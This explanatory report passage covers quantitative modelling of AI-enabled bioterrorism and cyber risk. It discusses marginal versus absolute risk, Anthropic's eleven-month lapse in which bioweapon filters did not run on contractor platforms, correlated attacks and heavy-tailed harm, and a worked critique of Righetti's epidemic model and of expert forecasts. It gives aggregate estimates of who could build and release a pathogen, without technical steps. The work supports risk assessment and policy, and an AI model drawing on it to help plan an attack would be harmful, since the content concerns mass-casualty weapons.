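A model's measured gain depends on what it is compared with. In Anthropic's planning trial, participants had two days to write a plan for a biological threat, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Opus 4 therefore multiplied the score by 2.5 compared with the internet, but only by 1.5 compared with Sonnet 4. Anthropic's threshold for requiring stricter safeguards was a 2.8-fold gain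 over the internet. If it had compared each new model with the one before, three 1.5-fold gains in a row would have multiplied the score by 3.4 without any of them reaching the threshold.

Rival companies create the same problem. Suppose five companies offer equally capable public models, and any one of them is enough to double the success probability of the rare attack. Together, the models add 2,000 expected deaths a year. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would use another, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no deaths. If each company instead compared its model with a world without AI, each would estimate 2,000 deaths, and the five estimates would add up to 10,000. Neither method gives the correct total. Dividing the 2,000 equally would assign 400 to each company, but this is a convention for sharing blame and does not predict what would happen if one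 of them left the market.

Small steps have the same effect over time. If each of ten successive models raises the success probability by 10% over the best model already available, each developer can report a modest increase, but expected deaths rise from 2,000 to about 5,200 a year after the tenth release.

A company deciding whether to release a model can compare it with existing ones, but a government writing a rule for all developers needs to know how much risk their models add together, which it can't find by summing the companies' own estimates. Anthropic assesses both the "marginal" risk from its own models and the "absolute" risk if every developer had similar models and practices. In February 2026, it rated both as very low. These ratings are too imprecise for a reader to calculate the difference between the two risks, but reporting both at least prevents a small marginal risk from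 being mistaken for the total.

How much harm a company's safeguards prevent depends partly on whether its competitors have them. If two companies have equivalent models and only one uses filters, attackers can use the other company's model, so the filters prevent little harm. Filters at both companies could prevent most of it. Each company might therefore conclude that filters are pointless if it looks only at its own marginal effect. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind as acknowledging that its framework reduces risk effectively for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

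Open models set a lower limit on the help attackers can get, because developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. If an open model already provides 80% of the gain that a company's best model would, perfect safeguards on the company's model can prevent at most the other 20%. The open model therefore reduces both the marginal risk from the company's model and the value of safeguarding it, even though attackers get more help than before.

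Assuming that a company's work doesn't affect rival models can make its contribution to risk look too small. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August 2026 report discusses several ways the company speeds up its competitors, including through developers who train their own models on Claude's answers. Without Claude, some of the rival models that make its marginal risk look small might have arrived later or been less capable.

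### Fifty thousand contractors without filters

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic said that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it worries about.

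Anthropic's February report underestimated the company's exposure. It listed up to 10,000 filter exemptions for a life sciences company and a few hundred for other users, besides government users with security clearances. There were about five times as many contractors as commercial exemptions, but the report did not include the platforms as a source of risk. In August, Anthropic raised its February rating from very low to low.

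Anthropic had an AI model search every message the contractors had sent. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the rest, all but 62 came from authorised safety testing. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen safety tests, and found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also says that finding this gap makes it more likely that there are others it doesn't know about.

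As The Next Web reports it, that reasoning includes no attempt rate for the contractors. Anthropic does estimate probabilities for a different danger, new weapons made by well-resourced groups. Mowshowitz reports these as a 1–10% chance that each group tries, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon. Anthropic's overall estimate ranges from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Multiplying the three low figures and the three high figures gives exactly a tenth of each end of that range, which suggests that Anthropic assumed about ten such groups. Mowshowitz asks how many groups there are and considers several of the probabilities too low. A count of well-resourced groups is little help in estimating how many of 50,000 individual contractors would make an attempt.

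Righetti's central attempt rates for epidemic weapons, 0.03 per million a year for people with STEM bachelor's degrees and 0.3 for biology PhDs, allow a rough estimate:

50,000 people × 0.03 to 0.3 per million per year × 11/12 of a year ≈ 0.0014 to 0.014 attempts

On these figures, the chance of even one attempt during the gap was between about 0.14% and 1.4%. This supports Anthropic's view that misuse was unlikely, but the expected harm was still not zero. To illustrate with invented figures, if missing filters raised an attempt's chance of success by one percentage point and a successful attempt killed a million people, the gap would have added 14 to 140 expected deaths.

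The calculation assumes that contractors were no likelier to attempt an attack than other people with the same education. That would be wrong if even a handful had sought the work because it offered unfiltered access, though most contractors were no more dangerous than anyone else. If one contractor made an attempt that year, the group's rate would be 20 per million, 67 times the higher of the two rates. Righetti's rates imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide. If 1% of those attackers had joined the group, the expected number of attempts by contractors over eleven months would be 0.024, nearly twice the upper estimate.

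Self-selection seems to have been weak, because an outsider who didn't know the filters were missing had no reason to take the job for unfiltered access, and the work attracts people who need the income. There is little direct evidence on how often skilled users with access turn to weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) quotes the company as saying it blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Their work may have had a legitimate purpose, so these cases don't give an attempt rate either.

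Searching the conversations provides better evidence than any general rate, but the strength of that evidence depends on the share of real attempts the search would miss. If it would catch nine out of ten, finding none reduces a prior probability of 1.4% to about 0.14%. If it would catch only half, the probability falls to 0.7%. This evidence is available only for gaps Anthropic has found. For other gaps, no search results can lower the estimate, and the number of people with access is also unknown.

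## Adding up attacks that are not independent

An analyst can calculate the expected number of successful attacks in a year from attempt rates and success probabilities, adjusted for safeguards. Calculating the chance of a year with none, or with many, also requires knowing whether attackers tend to succeed and fail together.

### From an expected number to a chance

If each attempt has a small chance of success and the attempts are independent, the number of successes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. Its only input is the expected number of successes, λ:

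chance of at least one success = 1 − exp(−λ)

If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, multiplying their chances of failure gives (1 − p)ⁿ as the chance that all of them fail. For small p this is very close to exp(−np), where np is the expected number of successes. The same formula works for groups with different success probabilities, because multiplying their exponentials adds their expected numbers of successes.

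The rare attack from the first section has 0.04 expected successes a year with AI, and the chance of at least one success is almost the same number, 3.9%. The gap between the two numbers grows as successful attacks become more common. Doubling the expected number of successes from 3 to 6 raises the chance of at least one only from 95% to 99.8%.

### Attackers who succeed or fail together

Suppose people make 10,000 attempts in a year, all relying on the same AI model. In one case, analysts know that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. In the other, the model's advice on a crucial step is equally likely to be wrong for everyone, so that nobody succeeds, or right for everyone, so that 0.2% succeed.

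| | Known rate of 0.1% | Rate equally likely to be 0 or 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| Chance of no successes | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance of 20 or more | 0.3% | 26% |

Averages add up the same way whether or not attempts are independent, so the expected annual harm is the same in both cases if severity is the same. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would still get the expected harm right, but would think a quiet year almost impossible and a very bad year unlikely.

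Having more attackers does not remove the problem. If each of a million attempts has a known 0.1% chance of success, the standard deviation falls from 32% of the expected number of successes to 3%, because good and bad luck cancel out. If the attempts share the same uncertainty about that chance, the standard deviation stays at about 100%, because they all still depend on the same advice.

Shared uncertainty of this size matters much less when even one success is unlikely. If the expected number of successes a year in the rare attack is equally likely to be 0 or 0.08, rather than fixed at 0.04, the chance of at least one success falls only from 3.9% to 3.8%. Attacks must be much more strongly linked to change the result substantially. If 99 years in 100 have no successes and the other has an expected four, the average is still 0.04 a year, but the chance of at least one success in a given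 year drops to about 1%, and a year with any successes has about four on average.

Attacks can also be related because they exploit the same weakness. Anyone who learns of a flaw in widely used software can exploit it on machines whose owners haven't fixed it. For insurers, this creates accumulation risk, the risk that many customers will make claims at once for the same reason. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that common ways of applying FAIR, a method for expressing cyber risk in money, can understate this risk and the largest losses. These approaches often treat factors as independent and use distributions in which extreme values are very rare or impossible.

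Imitation is different because it can change the average too. Suppose one success in the rare attack gets so much publicity that it prompts 100 more attempts, each with a 0.2% chance. Each success then leads to 0.2 further successes on average, those lead to 0.04 more, and so on:

1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

Counting imitators raises the expected number of successes from 0.04 to 0.05 but doesn't change the chance of at least one success. An analyst should make this adjustment only if the attempt rate leaves out imitators, since a rate taken from historical records may already include them.

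### Simulating a year

Modellers usually turn these figures into a distribution of annual harm by running a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which draws each uncertain input at random many times and collects the results. For each simulated year, the program draws a success rate, then a number of successes, then a severity for each success, and adds up the harm. It must make a single draw per year for any input that attackers share. If it drew the success rate (0 or 0.2%) separately for each of the 10,000 attempts, it would reproduce the left-hand column of the table.

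Averaging experts' estimates one factor at a time can understate the total harm, because an expert who expects a large increase in one factor may expect large increases in the others. Suppose one expert thinks AI will triple the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack, for a 27-fold increase in harm, while another expects no change. The average of their totals is a 14-fold increase, but averaging each factor first gives 2 × 2 × 2, an 8-fold increase. In their cyber models, Murray and colleagues keep each expert's views together by picking an expert at random and drawing every factor from that person's answers.

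*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, says that most current risk models treat one expert's uncertainties about different factors as independent, and that this assumption is "rarely justified". AI abilities tend to improve together, so an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But a risk model with five factors has ten pairs that could be related, and one with ten factors, like the ransomware model that Murray and colleagues gave to human experts, has 45. Estimating all those links might add more uncertainty than it removes.

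### Victims run out and defenders respond

In a product of fixed factors, doubling the number of attackers always doubles the harm, but real attackers run out of victims. If successful attacks fall at random on V possible victims, the expected number of different victims is:

V × (1 − exp(−successful attacks / V))

If 100,000 companies are vulnerable and attackers pick targets at random, 50,000 successful attacks would hit about 39,000 companies and 100,000 would hit about 63,000. Doubling the attacks therefore produces 61% more victims. Harm may rise by more than 61%, since a second attack on the same company also does damage, but a company that has just paid one ransom may be unable to pay another. Criminals who sell stolen data also compete on price, though a lower price does not reduce the victim's loss.

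Defenders also respond to attacks. Suppose attackers would succeed 20 times a year, but a month after the first success, defenders make changes that cut the rate by 80%. The first success comes after about 18 days on average, another 1.6 follow during the next month, and about 3.5 occur in the rest of the year, for a total of about 6 instead of 20.

Strengthening defences after an attack does little to reduce the expected harm from a rare attack whose first success does nearly all the damage. Righetti uses a similar argument to explain the focus on epidemics. Other biological attacks would have to happen more than ten times a year and kill over 100 people each time to reach 1,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti considers that unlikely, especially as society would strengthen its defences after the first few. An epidemic could kill far more people before anyone could prepare for a second.

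Murray and colleagues leave improvements in defence out of their models because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. They also acknowledge that criminals keep changing their methods. The Cl0p group, for example, used to both steal and encrypt victims' files, but increasingly it only steals them. Ransom payments can also vary widely from year to year, so models need constant revision and eventual replacement.

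A critic of these models argues that multiplying the factors misses large non-linear effects. Attacks could become much more numerous if a crime became very profitable, and the returns could shrink as losses led defenders to spend more on protection. The critic would ask experts to estimate the total damage directly, expecting them to account for these effects.

SaferAI's researchers agreed about the effects and said the biggest drawback of their models was probably that they are static. But they doubted that asking experts for a total would work better, because experts find narrow questions easier and might each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. The researchers could link the factors with a *copula*, a function that joins separate distributions and sets how closely they vary together. That would require more estimates from the same experts, and bad estimates could cancel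 the benefit. The critic replied that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, the method only hides their disagreement in the modeller's choice of structure.

The critic's two main examples imply opposite errors, so a fixed product may be too low or too high. Attackers can often make more attempts within days, while companies may take months to improve their defences. This suggests that the product is more likely to be too low soon after a new AI capability appears and too high later. SaferAI hopes to collect both kinds of estimate and check the detailed models against the totals, which would at least show how much the two differ.

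### What a Bayesian network adds

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the state of the first. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using such networks to judge when AI-enabled cyber risk becomes intolerable. It sketches one for phishing, in which criminals send messages that appear to come from someone the victim trusts. The network's variables include how believable the messages are, how many messages defenders detect and how fast defenders adapt.

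A hypothetical case with three variables shows the difference from a plain product. Defenders are equally likely to adapt quickly or slowly, and their speed directly affects each of the other two variables.

| Defenders adapt | Messages a year | Success rate | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly | 10 million | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Slowly | 30 million | 0.3% | 90,000 |
| Average | 20 million | 0.2% | 50,000 |

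Multiplying the average number of messages by the average success rate gives 40,000, which is too low because criminals send more messages when more of them work. The network multiplies within each row before averaging and gets 50,000. New evidence can also update the network's estimates. If investigators count 30 million messages, that implies defenders are slow, so the predicted success rate rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. Multiplying the averages would leave it at 0.2%.

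The tables grow quickly. If a variable depends on three others with four possible states each, someone has to supply probabilities for 64 combinations, and a fourth such influence makes it 256. There is little data on AI-enabled attacks to fill these tables, and the Berkeley paper warns that industry reports may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand for security products. Researchers also have to keep reviewing both the arrows and the numbers.

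The arrows in a standard network also can't form a loop, so the network can't directly represent attacks that change defences, which then change attacks. A modeller can get around this by giving each month its own variables, with January's attacks affecting February's defences, but a year then needs twelve copies of each variable and many more estimates. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues mentions other options, such as replacing simple models often or simulating attackers and defenders as individual agents, but participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

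A Bayesian network can still omit important links, since leaving out an arrow assumes that there is no direct influence. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but the number of attackers in theirs does not depend on how profitable the attack is, which is the link the critic asked about.

The Berkeley paper presents networks as an alternative to Monte Carlo simulation, which it says typically requires established historical data. Murray and colleagues use both, running simulations on their networks. Both they and Righetti take many of their inputs from expert judgement.

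### When a few events supply most of the harm

Severity is often *heavy-tailed*, meaning that rare, very large values account for much of the average. Nobody has yet started an epidemic as an act of terrorism, so Righetti estimates how severe one would be from natural epidemics. The main source is a 2021 study by Marani and others, who found that the sizes of epidemics since 1600 follow a power law. Righetti estimates 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to 10 million, counting only outbreaks that kill at least 10,000 people.

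Most of the sources Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to between 400,000 and 1.1 million, so these epidemics seem to account for more than half of the average. The forecasters Righetti consulted, especially the subject experts, thought that human-caused epidemics would kill that many people far less often than the historical data imply.

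An invented power law shows how this happens. Suppose the smallest epidemic kills 10,000 people, and the share of epidemics that kill more than x people is inversely proportional to the square root of x. If no epidemic can kill more than 100 million, the average is 1 million deaths. If the limit is 1 billion, the average is 3.2 million, although only 0.7% of epidemics kill more than 100 million. The median is about 40,000 in both cases. With the higher limit, an analyst would need records of roughly 150 epidemics to expect one that killed more than 100 million.

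Modellers often use a lognormal distribution instead, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution. Its mean and median have a simple relation:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The wider the range of plausible values, the further the mean lies above the median.

| Top of 90% interval ÷ bottom | σ | Mean ÷ median | Share of the mean from the largest 5% of values |
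|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 9.1 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 2.8 | 50 | 88% |

Righetti's interval for deaths spans a factor of 100. A lognormal distribution with that interval has a median of 1 million and a mean of 2.7 million, so Righetti's estimate of 2.5 million is close to the mean. The mean is the right choice for expected harm, and using the median would give less than half as much. An appendix to Righetti's report cites the same 2021 study for an average epidemic of about 300,000 deaths, but doesn't say what kind of average it is. Using that figure in the model would give about an eighth of the harm.

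The same difference affects attempt rates. In Righetti's estimate based on extreme beliefs, the median is 0.1 attempts a year in the US, but the mean is 0.46, or about one attempt every two years. Expected harm depends on this mean. The table also gives a mean waiting time of 47 years for one attempt, which is consistent with the mean rate because the possibility that attempts are extremely rare greatly increases the average wait but barely changes the average number of attempts a year.

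These gaps grow when modellers multiply uncertain factors. For independent lognormal factors the values of σ² add up, so if three factors each have an interval whose top is 100 times its bottom, the mean of their product is 19 times its median. A modeller who multiplies three such "best guesses" would therefore understate expected harm 19-fold if the guesses were medians rather than means.

Experts can also misestimate the deadliest attacks when they use a standard curve to describe them. Righetti gave reviewers an example in which half of attacks kill 10,000 people, 40% kill 100,000 and 10% kill 10 million. The average is about 1.05 million deaths (Righetti's report has a misprint of 1.4 million), and 96% of it comes from the deadliest 10% of attacks. A lognormal curve from 100,000 to 1 million misses those attacks and gives an average of 0.4 million. A curve from 100,000 to 10 million gives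 2.7 million because it also allows for larger events. Cutting that curve off at 10 million lowers the average to 1.7 million.

Murray and colleagues model damage per attack with a curve that has a fixed maximum, so their simulations cannot produce a larger loss. They say damage probably has a heavy tail and that modelling the tail separately would improve their estimates.

Analysts need to state whether a figure is a mean or a median, and what varies between the values it summarizes. Across possible years, the rare attack with AI has a mean of 4,000 deaths and a median of zero. Analysts who are unsure about the inputs also have a range of plausible values for that mean, and this range has its own mean and median. Righetti's baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year is the median of such a range, so the mean of the same simulations would be higher.

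## A bioterrorism estimate worked through

Righetti's model of lone attackers multiplies six quantities: the number of people in a group, the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could also manage the practical side of an attack, the attempt rate, the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. An epidemic here means an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

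Righetti runs the model for a baseline and for a scenario in which future AI systems pass two tests. In the first test, a trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of people with STEM bachelor's degrees to make the virus within three months. In the second, AI helps such people write an attack plan that expert judges give an average score of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study. The scenario assumes that nobody adds safeguards.

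### From inputs to result

The table uses the central values from Righetti's detailed results. Rows that begin with an equals sign are plain multiplication and do not come from Righetti's simulations.

| Step | PhDs, baseline | Bachelors, baseline | Others, baseline | PhDs, with AI | Bachelors, with AI | Others, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
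| × laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| × operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| = capable actors | 20,000 | 52,000 | 52,000 | 40,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 |
| × attempts per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| × chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| = yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.24% | 0.69% | 0.21% |

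Adding the groups' risks gives a yearly risk of 0.16% at baseline and 1.14% in the scenario. Righetti ran 100,000 Monte Carlo simulations and reports 0.15% at baseline (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% in the scenario (0.15% to 12.75%), so simple multiplication gives results close to the model's central estimates.

It is a rougher guide to the number of capable actors. The table implies 124,000 at baseline and 1.13 million in the scenario, while Righetti reports 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) and 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million). Some of the baseline gap comes from the "others", whose laboratory success rate is 0.05% in one of Righetti's tables and 0.1% in another. Using the lower rate would reduce the baseline total to 98,000 but barely change the risk, because that group contributes so little of it.

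In Righetti's estimate, the number of capable actors increases elevenfold, but the risk increases only sevenfold because most of the new capable actors belong to groups with much lower attempt rates than the PhDs, even after those rates double.

The 20% chance that a release starts an epidemic comes from multiplying three estimates. Righetti puts the chance that any known design could cause an epidemic at 40%, the chance that the attacker picks such a design at 50%, and the chance that it then spreads at 80%. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds up to 20%. Using 16% would lower every result by a fifth. This input is harder for outsiders to check than the others because Righetti relied on private conversations with experts and withheld some details as too sensitive to publish.

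The report's summary table also mislabels the operational row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". Righetti's text uses the same figures as the share who succeed, and only that reading comes close to the reported number of capable actors. The error is easy to miss because it hardly affects the baseline. Taken literally, the label implies success rates of 33% for PhDs and 67% for everyone else, which give a baseline risk of 0.17%. In the scenario, those rates give a risk of 2.4%, more than double Righetti's figure.

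### Where the increase comes from

Biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the baseline risk in the table. Righetti's simulations give a similar share, with a 0.35% yearly chance of an attack by PhDs, 0.1% by people with STEM bachelor's degrees and 0.05% by others. In the scenario, the risk from PhDs doubles, but their share of the total drops to about a fifth. People with bachelor's degrees account for two thirds of the increase.

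The scenario changes both laboratory success and, for everyone except PhDs, the attempt rate. Righetti does not separate the two effects, but they can be separated using the same multiplication.

| | Baseline attempt rates | Scenario attempt rates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline laboratory success | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| Scenario laboratory success | 0.69% | 1.14% |

If AI made people more successful in the laboratory but no more willing to try, the risk would reach about 0.7%. Nearly half of the increase therefore depends on the assumption that more novices try, for which Righetti has no data. The assumption matters only in combination with the gain in skill, because so few novices could succeed without it. Doubling their attempt rates alone would add only 0.04 percentage points.

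Righetti finds the same interaction in simulations that vary only the figures for people with STEM bachelor's degrees. Raising their laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their attempt rate to one per million leaves expected deaths below 33,000. Making both changes raises expected deaths to more than 100,000 a year.

Righetti assumes that help with planning, the other half of the scenario, only offsets the new capable actors' lower average ability, so the novices' operational rate stays at 26%. If it fell to 13% instead, the total would be about 0.7% rather than 1.14%.

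### Median and mean deaths

Multiplying the risks in the first table by Righetti's 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 4,100 deaths a year at baseline and 28,000 in the scenario. Righetti reports half as many, 2,000 and 14,000. Righetti calls these lower figures "expected deaths", but they are identified as medians in the report's discussion of the simulations and in the caption of its main chart. The 2.5 million, however, is close to a mean.

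The reported interval allows a rough estimate of the mean. If a lognormal distribution has 90% of its probability between 146 and 35,000 deaths, then:

median = √(146 × 35,000) ≈ 2,300

σ = ln(35,000 / 146) / 3.29 ≈ 1.67

mean = 2,300 × exp(1.67² / 2) ≈ 9,000

The median is close to Righetti's 2,000, which supports reading that figure as a median. The mean is four times as high. The scenario's interval, from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths, gives a median of 19,000 and a mean of 79,000. On these estimates, AI adds about 70,000 expected deaths a year, compared with the 12,000 in Righetti's abstract.

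The 70,000 figure is much less certain than the baseline mean. Righetti's reported median for the scenario is 14,000, so a lognormal curve does not fit the simulations very well, and multiplying 14,000 by four would give a mean of 56,000. Under either estimate, most of the mean comes from a minority of simulations in which several inputs are high at once. Someone who thinks those combinations are impossible should narrow the inputs rather than report the median, which leaves the combinations in the model but hides most of their contribution to expected harm.

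The choice also affects the dollar estimate. Righetti multiplies 12,000 deaths by $8.75 million, a figure US agencies use for the value of preventing one death, and gets about $100 billion a year. Using 70,000 deaths would give about $600 billion. Lost economic output adds comparatively little, at $0.57 million per death according to an appendix to the report.

Righetti also models a third scenario, in which AI also helps find a more dangerous virus. The number of capable actors stays at 981,000, but the chance that a release starts an epidemic rises from 20% to 30%, and deaths per epidemic rise from 2.5 million to 10 million. The reported risk increases only from 1.05% to 1.3% a year, while median deaths increase from 14,000 to 52,000 (4,000 to 985,000), so most of the additional harm comes from the increase in deaths per epidemic. The interval for deaths per epidemic is now 100,000 to 100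 million. The central value of 10 million matches neither the median (3 million) nor the mean (29 million) of a lognormal curve with that interval.

### Eleven reviewers

In March and April 2025, six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Righetti chose experts who had published differing views, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies expert and amateur prediction, recommended the superforecasters. The reviewers read a draft of the report, gave a range for each input and saw the result the model calculated from their answers. Their final overall judgement could differ from that result, and they could revise it after reading a summary of the other reviewers' reasons.

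The final judgement was partly a precaution, because the total would be too low if the estimates didn't account for success at one step making success at the next more likely. One reviewer found the steps confusing: "I lose track of what I think as I work through". Five doubted that operational success was useful to estimate.

The table gives medians, with the baseline first and the scenario second.

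| | Capable actors | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 89,000 → 981,000 | 0.15% → 1.05% | 2,000 → 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | not given | 0.1% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 |
| Six experts | 75,000 → 350,000 | 0.2% → 0.6% | 5,000 → 7,000 |

Righetti describes the reviewers' medians as similar, which is fair for the baseline, but the increases from AI differ more. Subtracting the baseline median from the median with AI gives 12,000 additional deaths a year in Righetti's estimate, 6,000 in the whole group's and 2,000 in the experts'.

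The experts' figures look odd because their median risk triples while their median deaths rise by only 40%. This can happen because the expert with the middle answer on risk may not be the one with the middle answer on deaths. With six experts, one unusual answer can also change a median a lot. The 2,000 figure is therefore weak evidence that experts expect little added harm, but it is also a reason not to treat the review as confirming the 12,000.

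Some of the reviewers' comments suggest why their increases were smaller. Three reviewers thought raising the scenario's attempt rates was too speculative. Leaving those rates unchanged in the calculation above gives a risk of about 0.7%, close to the reviewers' 0.6%. The experts also expected fewer new capable actors, and one reviewer thought the cost of equipment and materials would limit how many people AI could help.

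Both groups also thought that the chance of an epidemic after a release should depend on who made the virus, while Righetti uses 20% for everyone. One reviewer expected that molecular biologists could do a hundred to a thousand times as much harm as people with bachelor's degrees. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 20% for PhDs but only 5% for everyone else. The risk then rises from 0.13% at baseline to 0.46% in the scenario, a factor of three and a half instead of seven. Differences of this kind reduce the harm that AI adds far more than they reduce the baseline risk, because AI most helps the people whose attacks would do the least damage.

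The reviewers disagreed more widely than the group medians suggest. For some inputs, one reviewer's 90% interval lay entirely above another's. Righetti combines the intervals by taking the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends, which can make a divided group appear to agree on a middle range. If three people gave attempt rates of 0.001–0.01, 0.03–0.3 and 1–10 per million, the combined interval would be 0.03–0.3, which doesn't overlap with either of the other two. Even the combined intervals span a factor of about 10 for the number of capable actors, 100 for the risk of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

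### The Forecasting Research Institute survey

A larger group made forecasts without seeing Righetti's estimates. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for FRI in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems behind chatbots.) Righetti took evidence on persistence, laboratory success and attempt rates from this survey. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

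The main question was how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. The researchers then asked how the answer would change if AI passed various tests by early 2026. The table also includes the forecasts on a similar question that Parry and colleagues later collected in their study of the laboratory trial.

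| Condition | Median forecast for 2028 | Study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | Williams and colleagues |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | Williams and colleagues |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% | Williams and colleagues |
| The same, with two safeguards | 0.4% | Williams and colleagues |
| None, before the trial results | 0.3% | Parry and colleagues |
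| None, after the trial results | 0.2% | Parry and colleagues |
| A repeat of the trial in which 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% | Parry and colleagues |
| A repeat of the trial in which half succeed | 1.3% | Parry and colleagues |

The superforecasters gave answers similar to the experts', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

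One safeguard was a rule that the most capable models stay closed, with protection against users who try to get around their refusals. The other was a legal requirement that synthetic DNA sellers check their customers and orders. Together, they lowered the forecast from 1.25% to 0.4%. If 0.3% is the right baseline, they removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 90%.

That calculation probably overstates how much the safeguards reduce AI's contribution, because checks on DNA orders would also stop attackers who don't use AI. If the checks alone would have lowered the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%, then AI still adds 0.2 percentage points after both safeguards, twice the figure from simple subtraction. The closed-model rule would also have to take effect before any open model reached the dangerous capability.

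One of the survey's conditions came true almost immediately. Most participants did not expect AI to match the best virologists on the test until after 2030, but Williams and colleagues, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's forecast for 2028 should then have been 1.5%.

The forecasters in the later study began at 0.3% anyway. They were mostly different kinds of specialists, including virologists, and a larger share were superforecasters, so this does not show that anyone changed their mind. The 1.5% may also reflect more than the effect of one test result. Someone who expects AI to reach a score in 2031 but is asked to imagine it doing so in early 2026 may conclude that AI in general is advancing much faster than they thought. Their forecast then includes the danger from everything else they expect such AI to do by 2028.

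The laboratory trial changed forecasts less than its surprising result might suggest. Of the 65 people who answered the follow-up survey, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately started lower, at 0.18%, and ended at 0.10%. The forecasters as a whole also agreed more closely after seeing the results and one another's answers.

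Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about later repeats of the trial. The median forecast was that 7% of beginners with AI would complete the three tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If these forecasts are right, a gain like the one in Righetti's scenario is still years away. But such forecasts have a poor record, with errors in both directions. Forecasters predicted AI's result on the virology test about five years too late, and they greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory.

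### Comparing the estimates

Righetti's baseline of 0.15% and the survey's 0.3% describe different events. The survey includes laboratory accidents and attacks by larger groups or states, which Righetti's model leaves out, and its death threshold is ten times higher. The higher threshold should make little difference if Righetti is right about severity, because about 95% of the epidemics in the model would kill more than 100,000 people. Righetti suggests that accidents explain part of the gap. If accidents make up half of the survey's figure, the remaining risk equals Righetti's 0.15%, but nobody asked the participants for that split.

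For the scenario, Righetti cites what seems to be the closest question in the survey, on which the forecast rose from 0.3% to about 2%. This was presumably not the question about half of non-experts, because the forecast there rose less despite a much larger gain in ability. The later forecasters also expected a given gain to increase risk less. A 20-point advantage for beginners with AI raised their forecast from 0.3% to 0.7%, while in Righetti's model a 10-point gain increases risk sevenfold. Some difference is reasonable, because the tasks in the trial were easier than making a complete virus and the forecast includes accidents. If accidents again make up half of the 0.3% and do not change, a trial in which half of the beginners succeeded would raise the forecast risk of an attack from 0.15% to 1.15%, about the same increase as in Righetti's scenario.

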